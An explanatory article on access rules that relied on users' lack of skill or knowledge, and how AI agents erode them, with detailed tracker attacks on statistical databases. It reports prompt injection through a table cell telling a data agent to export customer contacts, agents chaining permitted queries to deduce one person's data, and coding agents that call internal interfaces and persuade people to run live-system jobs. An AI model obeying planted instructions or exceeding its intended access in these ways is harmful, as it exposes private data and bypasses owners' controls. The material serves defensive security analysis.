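# Access Controls That Relied on Unskilled Users, and What Happens When AI Agents Do the Querying

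## What does it mean for an access rule to rely on unskilled users?

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may read or change which data. Almost every organisation that keeps records on shared computers uses some form of it. For example, a hospital lets doctors but not canteen staff open patient files, and a company lets managers see the pay of their own teams. The rules usually set out what a person may ask for, and the system grants or refuses each request as it arrives. Few rules cover what a person could work out by combining several answers. For a long time that gap did little harm, because working things out took skill and a lot of spare time. AI agents that write and run database queries can now do that work cheaply.

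### Queries and permissions

A database keeps information in tables. *Systems Capacity for Data Security* (Gotlieb and Hume, 1972), a study for a Canadian government task force on privacy, describes a file as a set of records, each about one thing or person, and a record as a set of fields, such as a name or an address. In a modern table, the records are rows and the fields are columns.

A query is a request to such a table in a formal language, most often SQL. It can retrieve particular entries (the home phone numbers of everyone in the Leeds office) or compute a figure from many entries (the average salary in the Leeds office). Whoever writes it has to know which tables exist, what their columns are called and how one table links to another.

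The simplest way to set permissions is with a list. Gotlieb and Hume described an authorization table that records, for each body of data, which users may have access and whether they may read, change or delete it. Such lists are tedious to update when people change jobs, so many organisations attach permissions to roles instead. NIST, the US standards agency, describes role-based access control as a system in which each user has one or more roles and each role carries a set of privileges. A new nurse, for example, receives the nurse role and all its privileges.

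Permissions can also limit users to particular rows or columns. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a page from the manual of a widely used free database system, has working examples of both. In one, a table of customer accounts has a column for the responsible manager, and a rule shows managers only the rows with their own name. In another, an ordinary user called Alice may read everybody's name and home phone number but not the column of encoded passwords. The system rejects her request if she asks for the whole table, but returns every row if she lists only the columns she may read.

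Gotlieb and Hume argued in 1972 that people who prepare statistical summaries do not need to know whose record is whose, and so should have no access to the identifying fields.

### Asking and deducing

Hiding the identifying fields is not enough. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the standard illustration. An electrical engineering department has one female professor. Someone gets the total salary of all the professors and subtracts the total salary of the male professors. The difference is her salary, even though both totals look harmless and neither query uses a name.

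PostgreSQL lets certain integrity checks, such as the check that no two rows share an account number, bypass the row access rules, and its manual warns that this can leak information. A user who tries to add a row with an account number that a hidden row already uses gets an error, which reveals that the hidden row exists.

*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) explains why ordinary access control is not enough for a database. An operating system can break a complicated operation into separate accesses and check each one on its own, but in a database the right decision also depends on what the user has already learned. In the paper's model, UNKNOWN is the set of facts the user must not learn, and KNOWN is the set of facts the user has. Each answer enlarges KNOWN, and the database has failed once the two sets share a member. KNOWN may include facts that were never in the database,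 such as a colleague's salary overheard at lunch.

Their worked example concerns nine political donors, C1 to C9. Users may ask only for the total given by donors who share an attribute: industry, political leaning, region, or how much favour the administration shows them. That makes twelve possible queries, each covering three donors. The sugar industry (C4, C5 and C6) gave $120,000, and the Northeast (C1, C4 and C5) gave $90,000. Subtract one from the other and C4 and C5 cancel, which leaves

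C6 − C1 = $30,000.

After two queries, anyone who already knows what C1 gave can work out what C6 gave. Others can use the remaining totals to write each donor's gift in terms of C1's, until the last equation can be solved for C1's gift, $60,000, and the other eight follow. This takes only school algebra, but it is tedious, and somebody first has to notice that it would work.

### The cost of working it out

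Some facts follow from the answers to permitted requests, together with what the user already knew. If an access rule does what its owner wanted, those facts include no secrets beyond what the owner meant to release. A *skill-dependent access rule* is one where they do include other secrets, and only the effort of deriving them keeps users from learning them.

For any fact in that difference, write *c* for what it costs a given user to derive and *v* for what it is worth to that user. The fact stays private as long as *c* exceeds *v* for everyone with access. Gotlieb and Hume described security in general this way: its extent depends on what it costs an intruder to get past the locks, relative to the value of the data to him. A skill-dependent rule has no lock at the crucial point. The whole of *c* is labour, and it has three parts:

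*c* = *c*(find) + *c*(ask) + *c*(combine)

An access rule can rely on how hard it is to learn that something exists. All staff may have permission to open a salary spreadsheet in a forgotten shared folder, but none of them do because they don't know it's there. Congdon (2026) reports in *To the Agents This place is not a place of honor* that internal software interfaces at his workplace were accidentally protected in the same way until coding agents removed that protection.

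To ask a database a question, a user has to turn it into a query that runs and means what they intended. Most employees with a database login cannot write a query that links three tables. Combining the answers mostly takes time, because the user has to collect them, line them up, notice which ones overlap and do the arithmetic.

A data agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, writes and runs the database queries and code, and reports the results. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user supplies only a goal. The agent splits the goal into a chain of permitted queries and combines the results itself. The user doesn't need to know SQL, or even that subtraction can give the answer.

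In this invented example, a sales manager wants to know a colleague's bonus before his own pay review, and the information is worth $200 to him. No one may query individual bonuses, but managers may query totals. A competent analyst would need three hours to find the right tables, three to get the queries right, and four to work out the colleague's bonus by comparing totals. At $60 an hour, those ten hours would cost $600, which is $400 more than the information is worth to the manager, so he doesn't try.

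A year later the company gives its managers a data agent. The same job now takes ten minutes of his attention, worth $10, and $2 in usage charges, which leaves him with a net gain of $188.

The permissions did not change between the two years. He can run the same queries and get the same answers, and an auditor would find identical settings. But finding the bonus now takes $12 of labour instead of $600. That also puts more facts at risk, because idle curiosity is enough to justify spending $12, while a fact had to matter a great deal to somebody to justify spending $600.

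The example leaves out the fear of getting caught, which one could subtract from *v*, though it may not reduce *v* much for this kind of snooping. Gotlieb and Hume advised owners to log every failed access attempt and to consider an alarm when failures became more frequent than normal error would explain. But a user who sends only permitted queries creates no failed attempts to log. Wang and colleagues likewise expect such an attack to go unnoticed because each query stays within policy.

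The owner of a password system can calculate how much work guessing takes and increase it at will, since each extra random letter multiplies the number of possibilities by 26. The owner in the bonus example had no such control. The ten hours were a side effect of awkward software and of how few people could use it, and the owner had no way to keep them at ten. It is fair to say that all security depends on effort in the end. A password only makes guessing laborious, and Denning and Schlorer measured the security of a control partly by how hard it is to circumvent.

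### Three other failures

When an AI agent gives out data it should have withheld, the cause is often more ordinary than an access rule that relied on unskilled users, and the remedy is different.

The permissions may be broken, meaning that the owner wrote a correct rule but the software does not enforce it. For example, a customer who changes a number in a web address can see another customer's invoice. The fix is to make the software enforce the existing rule. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* reports that broken access control ranks first in the 2025 list of web application risks from OWASP, a non-profit security project.

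The agent may also hold more rights than the person using it. In many deployments, according to Wang and colleagues, the data agent connects to the database through one shared account that can read far more than most users are allowed to. The database cannot tell which user is making a request. In the paper's example, a user requests a data dictionary with sample rows for every tax table, and the agent opens a restricted table of taxpayers' personal details and returns records that the user's own account could not reach. In such deployments, the owner has to limit the agent's rights to those of the user it is acting for.

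With planted text, by contrast, the user may be innocent. An outsider writes an instruction into a field that the agent later reads, and the agent obeys it as though it came from the user. Wang and colleagues give the example of an accountant who asks an agent to reconcile quarterly figures. One table cell contains an instruction to export the full customer contact list as well, and the agent does so. The general name for this is prompt injection. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on large language models, and excessive agency, the risk from agents that have more power than their task requires, ranks third.

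Unlike these cases, another case from the same study does involve a rule that relies on unskilled users. A user asks the agent for the whole country's tax total, then for the same total without the North region, which has only one taxpayer. The agent answers both questions, as policy allows, and the difference between the two totals is that taxpayer's exact bill.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replacing the agent with a skilled, patient human who uses the requester's own login, on a system that enforces its written rules perfectly. The invoices would no longer leak, because the software would apply the rule. The person could not open the restricted tax table, because the login has no right to it. The contact list would not get out either, because a sensible person would not follow instructions written in a table cell. But the taxpayer in North would still be exposed, because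 a skilled person could find the information without breaking any written rule.

A real incident can have more than one of these causes. Wang and colleagues attribute their combined-query attacks to both the over-broad shared account and the lack of any check on what the answers reveal together. A successful attack of this kind therefore does not by itself prove that the user's own permissions were too loose.

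### Where the problem was first studied

Research on combined answers began with statistical databases, which provide counts, sums and averages for groups but are meant to keep the individual records secret. A census is one example. Part of a hospital system can work the same way. Denning and Schlorer describe a system in which doctors read a patient's record directly, while administrators may see only summaries.

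Census agencies had dealt with the problem for decades, but they could inspect and edit their tables before publishing them. An online system has to answer new queries as users submit them. Hoffman (1969) surveyed the legal and technical safeguards then available for computerised personal files. Denning and Schlorer trace computer scientists' interest in deduction from online databases to a study Hoffman wrote soon afterwards with W. F. Miller.

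From early on, researchers in this field assumed a skilled adversary. Dobkin and colleagues required that no sequence of queries be enough to deduce exact information about an individual, and they allowed for users who already knew some of the secret values. *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems* (Lipton and Wong, 1984) defined inference as the transformation of unclassified values into confidential ones, and also considered users with expert knowledge.

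Part of the reason is that a census office promises people their answers will stay confidential, with no exception for users who are good at algebra. The office also cannot see what a user already knows, so nobody can check whether a defence that depends on the user's ignorance will hold. And the people who query statistical databases for a living are statisticians, and a page of subtraction will not deter them. Schneider gives the general principle in *Schneider on Security* that designers should identify the threat before they choose defences, or they may build a system that resists the wrong adversary. He also notes that motivation can make up for a lack of funding.

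The assumption made the problem hard. Denning and Schlorer report that most studies until the late 1970s came to negative results. Every control researchers could think of seemed easy to get around, held back too much useful information, or was impractical to compute. For instance, users could get around minimum group sizes with trackers, which are query conditions that pad a forbidden group until it is large enough to pass. By 1983 Denning and Schlorer were more hopeful, because researchers had begun to find controls that might keep both leaks and lost information at acceptable levels for a reasonable cost.

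## What happens to files and internal interfaces that people could open but never found?

In the example of the manager and his colleague's bonus, most of the work was writing queries and comparing totals. The salary spreadsheet in the forgotten folder requires no calculation, so the only barrier is finding it. American lawyers have argued about this kind of protection, called practical obscurity, since the 1980s.

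### Practical obscurity

The phrase entered American law through a dispute over one man's criminal record. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for its records on four members of the Medico family, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. According to the Reporters Committee, the two sued in 1979 under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. The FBI released the files of three Medicos after they died, but withheld the file of the last brother, Charles.

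The requesters wanted only information that was already on public record. Arrests and convictions are public events, and courthouses keep files on them. A federal appeals court agreed that Medico's privacy interest in such facts was minimal at best.

In 1989 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stevens described a vast difference between the records somebody might find after a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. He pointed out that the FBI had spent federal money compiling these summaries, which showed that their contents were not otherwise freely available. Forty-seven of the 50 states placed substantial restrictions on their own summaries, although the individual events in them were public. The Court adopted the Government's phrase "practical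 obscurity".

The Court then held, as a general rule, that an outsider's request for law enforcement records about a private citizen is an unwarranted invasion of privacy if it seeks no official information about a government agency. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the outcome but thought the rule too broad. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress whose five-year-old conviction for tax fraud the FBI could now keep from voters.

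The ruling left the courthouse files as open as before. It could protect Medico because a single agency held the summary and could refuse to release it. Once the underlying records are easy to search, nobody can refuse access. According to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on *practical obscurity*, travel, the passage of time and the limits of indexing used to protect such records, and all of these barriers shrink when records go online. *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* (Davis, 2001) reconsidered the doctrine for electronic records.

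Ardia writes in *Privacy and Court Records* that American court files contain social security numbers and the names of sexual assault victims, which caused little concern while the files were hard to search. He argues that responsibility for balancing privacy and openness has to pass from court staff to litigants. Litigants could then protect sensitive details by leaving them out when they file.

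An employer's shared drives resemble the courthouses more than they resemble the FBI. Staff may open each file, and nobody has compiled a summary. An AI agent can compile one on request for anyone with a login. (When the summary joins scattered facts about one person, it can also reveal things that none of the files contains, which is a separate problem.)

### Interfaces that nobody was supposed to use

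In May 2026, Congdon described software that his team maintains and other engineers at his company build on. Those engineers are supposed to call its official interfaces, the functions that the team documents and supports, and not its internal ones. In an audit, he and a coworker found other teams' programs calling the internal interfaces in ways his team had never intended. AI had generated much of that code, but he adds that this means little because AI generates most code anyway.

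The team had made some of these interfaces available from the start for a few narrow uses inside the company. It kept a list of permitted callers, but the list was too coarse to keep everyone else out. In practice, access depended on skill, and few people knew enough about the interfaces to try. A coding agent can read through the layers of the software, work out how they fit together and call an internal function if that gets the job done.

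The other leaks involved interfaces that were properly private until somebody changed one setting in Bazel, a build tool in which each package of code declares which other packages may use it. Such a change often looks harmless, and a reviewer can easily miss it in a large batch of changes. Congdon notes that the batches have been getting larger, and their descriptions more polished regardless of the quality of the work. Keeping these interfaces private therefore depended on reviewers noticing the change.

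Nobody in this story was looking for secrets. The code worked, but it could break later because it depended on internals that the team would eventually change. Congdon also describes cases with higher stakes. An agent on a developer's machine can send requests to any internal service that the developer's credentials give it access to. He has also seen agents find internal jobs that modify live systems and persuade people to run them.

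Most of his fixes change what an agent sees first. Agents tend to use whatever is well documented, so he recommends describing the official interfaces clearly. He also recommends moving the misused functions into sealed private packages with prominent warnings at the top, and giving packages near the boundary an instruction file that tells coding agents to avoid accidentally exposing anything. One sample warning forbids any use without explicit human approval, then continues with text that American researchers drafted to keep people in the distant future away from buried nuclear waste.

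Congdon describes only one company and doesn't count the interfaces involved, so his account shows that this happens but not how often.

### How an assistant finds the forgotten file

The same thing happens with documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It answers questions using a company's own material, much of which is stored in SharePoint, a system of internal websites and shared folders.

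The problem begins when somebody shares a file too widely, long before anyone asks a question. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a Microsoft blog post, attributes most of this oversharing to configuration and little to malice. A site's privacy setting may give the whole organisation access, "everyone" may be the default choice when an employee shares something, or a folder's permissions may no longer match those of its site. The ready-made group "everyone except external users" also sounds restrictive but includes the entire staff.

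Next, the software indexes the files. Microsoft explains that the index represents each piece of content as a vector (a list of numbers) and places content with similar meanings close together. It adds new documents daily from SharePoint sites that two or more people can open. Indexing is automatic, and administrators can exclude individual sites but can't switch it off.

When an employee types a question, Copilot searches the index for related material before passing the question to the language model. Keyword search finds a document only if the searcher guesses a word in it, but this search also covers related meanings. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search extends to words such as "elated" and "amazed". Similarly, an employee who asks what people in her grade earn could reach a spreadsheet called "FY25 bands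 final", which she would never have thought to look for.

Copilot uses only material that she already has permission to open. It adds the relevant passages to her question, sends both to the language model, consults the company's data again when the response comes back, and shows her the answer. The permission check works throughout, and the spreadsheet passes it because she has permission to open the file.

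Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives a similar example, in which somebody has shared a site of sensitive HR documents with everyone except external users. The site could go unnoticed while people had to navigate there by hand, but Copilot brings up its contents when an employee asks a matching question, even if the employee isn't snooping. A thief who takes over an employee's account can also use Copilot to search every document that account can reach.

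In the earlier sum, *c*(find) falls to the effort of typing one question, and the other two parts were already close to zero. Some files are still hard to find. When an employee creates a link that works for the whole company, this does not by itself add the file to the company-wide index. The link adds the file only to the personal index of each person who has followed it.

Microsoft calls oversharing the largest data security risk that organisations face when they deploy Copilot. It also sells tools for cleaning up oversharing, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the risk itself follows from how the index and permissions work.

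### The Instagram takeovers

A widely reported case from 2026 looks similar but has a different cause. Meta announced in March that all Facebook and Instagram accounts would get an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*. Attackers used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be in the account owner's region. They then simply asked the assistant to change the email address on the account, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram*.

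The Instagram breach began on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31, according to Meta's filing with the state of Maine, as reported in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support*. The filing lists 20,225 people affected. That number may be too high because it may include some rightful owners who had reset their own passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

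In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, Meta maintains that the support tool itself worked as intended. According to the letter, a bug in separate code kept the system from properly checking whether the email address belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. The attackers could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

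On that account, this was a broken permission, since Meta never meant to let anyone reset a stranger's password.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* argues for another reading, that a human support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. Much authorisation has always depended on the judgement of such people, and engineers built the systems behind them assuming they would exercise it. Meta's letter doesn't mention human judgement, so this is an interpretation. It seems plausible to me for the most famous accounts, which included the Obama White House account, but less so for the thousands of ordinary ones, where a support worker would have had little reason for suspicion.

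In both kinds of failure, the protection had come from people not knowing where the file was or from a clerk's suspicion. Neither was listed as a security measure, so nobody had a reason to replace it when an AI system took over.

### Were the permissions always wrong?

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot bypasses no permissions and that what it turns up results from years of poor data management. Congdon partly agrees. He writes that all the interfaces should have been locked down anyway, but that people could once rely on obscurity in borderline cases and no longer can.

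This is largely right about blame, but it assumes that a careful owner would have set the permissions differently, which isn't always so. Suppose that in 2019 a finance team opens a project folder to all staff, because forty people in six departments need it and listing them would take an afternoon. The team expects about forty readers and gets about forty, so the broad setting has the same effect as an exact one. Tightening it would have taken an afternoon and annoyed anyone left off the list, to prevent something that wasn't happening. Once anyone can find the folder by asking an AI agent a question, tightening the setting is worth the afternoon.

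Some of these permissions are still appropriate. Nobody in the Medico case proposed closing courthouse records to the public. Similarly, a company may want any employee with a reason to be able to read old disciplinary guidance or committee minutes, without wanting an assistant to show them to everyone unprompted.

The objection also leaves the owner with a practical problem, because a large company can't correct all its permissions before it switches on an assistant. Petri accepts this and advises companies to hide the obvious high-risk areas from Copilot first, then look for the less obvious ones.

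### Removing access that nobody needs

Least privilege is the principle that each person or program should have only the access its work requires. For old files, this means finding and removing permissions that are no longer needed. This is the most thorough remedy, because a user whose permission has been removed can't open the file with any current or future tool.

Cleaning up broad permissions also removes some useful access. Microsoft rates both the effort and the impact on users as medium, and warns that the clean-up may affect people who rely on those permissions. The work has to be repeated as new files, group members and sharing links accumulate.

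According to Minasyan, Microsoft's weekly risk assessment covers a company's 100 most active SharePoint sites by default. A forgotten folder is unlikely to be on one of them, so administrators have to order a custom assessment or search for inactive sites separately. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) describes a tool that contacts the owners of stale sites and, if they don't reply, archives the content or makes it read-only. The choice matters because Microsoft's index doesn't cover archived SharePoint data, while making a salary list read-only doesn't stop people from reading it.

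In an emergency, an administrator can restrict a site to one chosen group, overriding every other permission on it. The restriction takes effect immediately, but it also locks out anyone the administrator forgot to include.

### Hiding files from the assistant

A company can also make the files harder to find without changing their permissions. With one setting, an administrator can stop Copilot and company-wide search from returning a site's contents. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* states that people with access can still open the files. Files that a user had recently worked with used to appear in results anyway. In August 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* reported that Microsoft was ending this exception and removing the Copilot buttons from sites with the setting on.

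This effectively recreates practical obscurity by hand. It works on Copilot because Microsoft designed Copilot to respect the setting. A different agent that logs in as the user and opens one folder after another could still reach the files, since the permissions haven't changed.

Restricting what Copilot can find also affects ordinary search, and Microsoft warns that overusing such restrictions can harm both. An administrator who takes a site out of the index entirely removes it from both, because Microsoft offers no way to exclude it from only one. If that site holds the payroll files, the payroll clerk can't search them either.

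The reverse approach is to give the assistant a separate collection and hide the rest. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a setting that limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of approved sites, plus whatever each user owns or has opened before. Microsoft presents it as a way to gain time to audit permissions. For trial deployments, Minasyan suggests listing up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. Forgotten folders are safe because nobody will have put them on the list, but the setting also hides useful reports that everyone has forgotten, and finding those is a large part of the assistant's purpose.

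Companies can also block Copilot from processing any file that carries a particular sensitivity label. Employees may still read the file, but Copilot won't help them summarise or compare it. The block works only if a person or an automatic scan has labelled the file, and a carelessly shared file may well have no label.

Congdon's warning labels restrict legitimate use the least, because an engineer with a good reason can still ask for approval and go ahead. They suit his case because the agents had no particular interest in the forbidden functions and would use an official one if it worked. Labels don't stop someone who wants the secret, and a notice reading "confidential salary data, do not open" helps a snooper find it.

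### Tying each request to a person and a task

Stack Overflow describes Meta's assistant as a confused deputy, a program that is manipulated into using its privileges on behalf of a less privileged party. In the standard example, from 1988, a user who wasn't allowed to write to a billing file did so through a compiler that was.

The remedy is to attach the requester's verified identity to every action and check it outside the language model. Stack Overflow's sample code takes the identity from the login session, which nothing typed into the chat can change. This would also fix the problem of data agents that reach a database through one shared account with too many permissions. Users normally wouldn't lose any legitimate access.

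Account recovery is an exception because people who use the tool are locked out and have no login session to take an identity from. The sample code would turn away the people the tool was meant to help. Meta plans instead to compare the email address with the one on file before it sends a link. That stops the attack, but anyone who has also lost access to the old mailbox will need another way to recover their account.

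For overshared files, identity checks achieve nothing further. Copilot already knows who is asking and applies that person's permissions, which are the problem.

Task-limited authority goes further. Stack Overflow recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover one job, so that an agent with permission to summarise a customer's open tickets can't refund the customer's last order. An agent drafting a sales report would get access to the sales folder for an hour and wouldn't come across the HR site, even if somebody had shared it carelessly. A determined snooper could still describe a task that seemed to need the HR site, so someone would have to review such requests or write a rule to screen them.

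It is hard to know in advance what access a task needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent often discovers this only while it works, and that constant requests for permission would wear users out. No folder is the obvious place to look for the answer to a question such as "has anyone here dealt with this supplier before?" Narrow access will miss the answer, and access wide enough to find it brings back the original exposure. Human approval is easier to justify for rare, irreversible actions such as payments and deletions, for which Stack Overflow recommends either human approval or a firm rule.

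### Letting software decide who gets access

Software might be able to judge requests when people can't judge them all. In 2025 Meta described a design of this kind for its data warehouse, the central store that analysts across the company query. Engineers used to find data by asking teammates or reading other people's code, and owners could grant access to closely related teams. Meta found that such local decisions were harder to sustain once AI systems began working across many parts of the warehouse.

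In Meta's new design, one agent acts for the person who wants data and another for the team that owns it. The user's agent can suggest a less restricted table, rewrite a query to avoid restricted columns, arrange a limited preview, or draft a permission request and negotiate with the owner's agent. The owner's agent handles requests according to the team's written procedures and helps set the team's access rules. Humans still oversee the permission requests, though Meta expects to give the agents more autonomy over time.

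The preview is for someone who needs a brief look at a table before deciding whether to use it. The user's agent infers the person's purpose from their recent activity. If an engineer was alerted to a failed data pipeline at midnight, for instance, their next request is probably related to fixing it. The owner's agent then checks which data the query touches, and a language model produces a decision with reasons. Fixed rules check that decision for risk, in case someone has attacked the agent or it has malfunctioned. Each employee also has a daily data allowance based on normal use.

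This preserves more useful access than a flat refusal would. The allowance should stop an employee from copying a whole table, but one colleague's salary is so little data that it could fit within the allowance. Limits on the number of queries have a similar weakness. An agent that directs people to unrestricted tables will also direct them to tables that somebody left unrestricted by mistake. Meta tests the system daily on past requests, but its description gives no accuracy figures.

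Wu and colleagues do give figures for a simpler task. They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of personal data that a tool requested, participants chose whether to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. The researchers then built a model to predict the firm answers, "always" and "never". It combined a language model, which was given some of the person's earlier decisions, with a method that uses the decisions of people who answered similarly.

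The model was right 85.1 percent of the time, but a program that approved everything would have been right 69 percent of the time, because that share of the answers was "always". Without any of the person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9 percent of the time. Its most confident predictions were 94.4 percent accurate, but these covered about a quarter of the requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

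For privacy, the worst mistake is to share data that the person would have refused to share, and the full model made this mistake in about 15 percent of refusals. Even a model that predicted users' choices perfectly would repeat their errors. Participants agreed to share data about 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed that a tool needed it.

Those participants were also deciding about their own data. With an overshared HR file, the user has every reason to say yes, and nobody asks the colleagues whose pay is listed in it.

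## How do permitted totals reveal one person's record?

Unlike the salary spreadsheet in the forgotten folder, which showed each person's pay, a statistical database answers only questions about groups. The obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that this is almost never enough, although many designers and users in the 1970s believed it was. A user can work out the refused answers by adding and subtracting a few permitted ones.

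### The model

The database has *n* records, one for each person. Users can select people by the category fields in these records, such as sex or department, and total the data fields, such as salary. A field may be both. Queries can't use names. Every answer is exact, and nobody changes the records during the attack.

A user selects a group with a condition that joins category values with AND, OR and NOT. The records that match the condition are its query set. For a condition C, the database's answer, q(C), is either the number of matching records or the sum of some data field over them. The attack depends on the fact that if two groups share no members, their combined total is the sum of their separate totals.

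The paper's example is a made-up college of mathematical sciences with twelve people:

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($K) | Political gifts ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | CS | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Math | Professor | 15 | 100 |
| Cook | F | Math | Professor | 25 | 200 |
| Dodd | F | CS | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Engel | M | Stat | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Stat | Professor | 22 | 150 |
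| Grady | M | CS | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Math | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | CS | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Jones | M | Stat | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
| Knapp | F | Math | Professor | 25 | 100 |
| Lord | M | CS | Student | 3 | 0 |

The user can't see this table. He knows from elsewhere that Dodd is a female computer science professor, and he wants her salary.

### Why the database must also refuse large groups

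If there is no minimum group size, a user can easily get one person's salary from permitted totals. He asks how many female computer science professors there are, gets the answer 1, and then asks for the total salary of that group, which is that one professor's salary. To prevent this, the database must refuse any query that matches fewer than some minimum number of records, *k*.

A minimum group size alone doesn't help much, because a user can turn a small group into a large one with NOT. The user can ask for the total salary of everybody ($194K), then for the total of everybody who is not a female computer science professor ($179K). The second query covers eleven of the twelve people, but subtracting its total from the first leaves $15K, the salary of Dodd, the only female computer science professor. Wang and colleagues' attack on a data agent used the same kind of exclusion when it asked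 for the national tax total without the North region.

The database therefore also has to refuse query sets that leave out fewer than *k* people, and it answers only when

*k* ≤ size of the query set ≤ *n* − *k*.

With *k* = 2 in the twelve-person college, a permitted total can cover from 2 to 10 people. Anderson writes in the textbook *Security Engineering* (2001) that designers often forget the upper limit.

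Strictly applied, the rule also forbids releasing the total for all twelve people. Denning points out in her textbook, *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982), that databases may as well release it, since anyone can calculate it by adding the totals for men and women.

### The individual tracker

In 1975 Jan Schlorer, who worked with medical databases, found a way around both limits. The user splits what he knows about the target into two parts. For Dodd, let A be "female" and B be "computer science professor". The group "A and B" contains only Dodd, so the database refuses to answer questions about it. But it will answer questions about A, which covers five women, and about "A and not B", which covers the four women other than Dodd. The condition "A and not B" is called Dodd's individual tracker, because it helps the user track down facts about her. The women consist of those four and Dodd,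 so

q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A and not B).

The user first applies this to counts and gets 5 − 4 = 1, which confirms that only one person fits his description. Then he applies it to salaries:

$90K − $75K = $15K.

Schlorer's original version worked even on a database that gave out only counts, though the user had to guess. Suppose he suspects that Dodd earns $25K. He asks how many people are in the tracker group *or* are women earning $25K. The answer is 4, the same as for the tracker group alone, so Dodd doesn't earn $25K. When he tries $15K, the answer rises to 5, so she earns $15K. Denning and colleagues note that the version with sums, which they credit to Palme, is much more efficient because it gives the figure without guessing.

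Sometimes one of the two groups is too small to query. If the college raised *k* to 5, it would answer only queries that match 5, 6 or 7 people, so it would refuse the query about the tracker group of four women. Schlorer's remedy was to add the same irrelevant people, whom he called a mask, to both groups. The two male administrators can serve as the mask here. With them added, the group of five women becomes seven people who earn $120K, and the group of four becomes six people who earn $105K. The difference is still $15K because the administrators' pay cancels out.

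The method does require the user to know enough to single out the target. If he knew only that Dodd was a woman in the computer science department, his description would also fit Irons, a student. He could then learn that one of the two earns $15K, but not which one. (If both had earned $15K, he would have learned Dodd's salary anyway.)

### One tracker for everybody

An individual tracker works for one person, and the user has to find another for the next. Denning and colleagues introduced the general tracker, a single condition T that works for every refused query in the database. The only requirement is that T's query set has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records. For the college with *k* = 2, this means between 4 and 8 people. "Male" matches seven, so it qualifies. (The paper's worked example prints the upper limits as 11 and 9 instead of 10 and 8, which doesn't fit its own formulas.)

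The user begins by finding the total for the whole database, Q, from two permitted queries:

Q = q(T) + q(not T).

Now take a condition C that the database refuses because it matches fewer than *k* people. The user asks for "C or T" and for "C or not T". Everybody is either in T or outside it, so between them the two queries cover the whole database. The people in C are in both queries, so they count twice, and everyone else counts once. The two answers therefore add up to Q plus q(C), which gives

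q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q.

The database will always answer both queries. T alone has at least 2*k* people, so "C or T" can't be too small. It can't be too large either, because T has at most *n* − 2*k* people and C adds fewer than *k*, for a total below *n* − *k*. The group outside T also has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people, so the same reasoning applies to the second query.

For Dodd, with T as "male", the queries are:

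| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104K |
| Women | 5 | $90K |
| Men, or female CS professors | 8 | $119K |
| Women, or female CS professors | 5 | $90K |

The first two rows give Q = $194K. The last two then give

$119K + $90K − $194K = $15K.

Dodd is a woman, so the second and fourth rows are the same group, and the calculation reduces to the total for the men and Dodd together minus the total for the men alone. The longer formula is useful because the user doesn't need to know which side of T the target is on, or whether C has people on both sides.

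When the database refuses C for being too large, the user applies the same trick to the people outside C and subtracts the result from Q:

q(C) = 2Q − q(not C or T) − q(not C or not T).

For instance, the database refuses to give the total political gifts of everyone who is male or a professor, because that group has eleven members. The formula gives this total as 2 × $1,195 − $695 − $510 = $1,185. Irons is the only person outside the group, so the user can also subtract $1,185 from everyone's total of $1,195 to learn that she gave $10.

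This takes at most five queries, the figure Denning gives. Finding Q takes two, and a group that is too small takes two more. If the user doesn't know whether C is too small or too large, he can start with "C or T". If the system refuses that query, C is too large, and he then needs the two queries in the other formula. He can reuse Q, so each further salary takes only two or three queries.

A condition T that meets the size requirement works for every C, but one that fails it may still work for a particular person. With *k* = 3, a general tracker for the college would need exactly six members, and the statistics department has only three. Using "statistics" as T still gives Dodd's correct salary, because both padded groups happen to be of permitted size, but it fails for the total pay of the two administrators. Proving that no general tracker exists therefore doesn't prove that the records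 are safe.

### How common trackers are, and how fast they turn up

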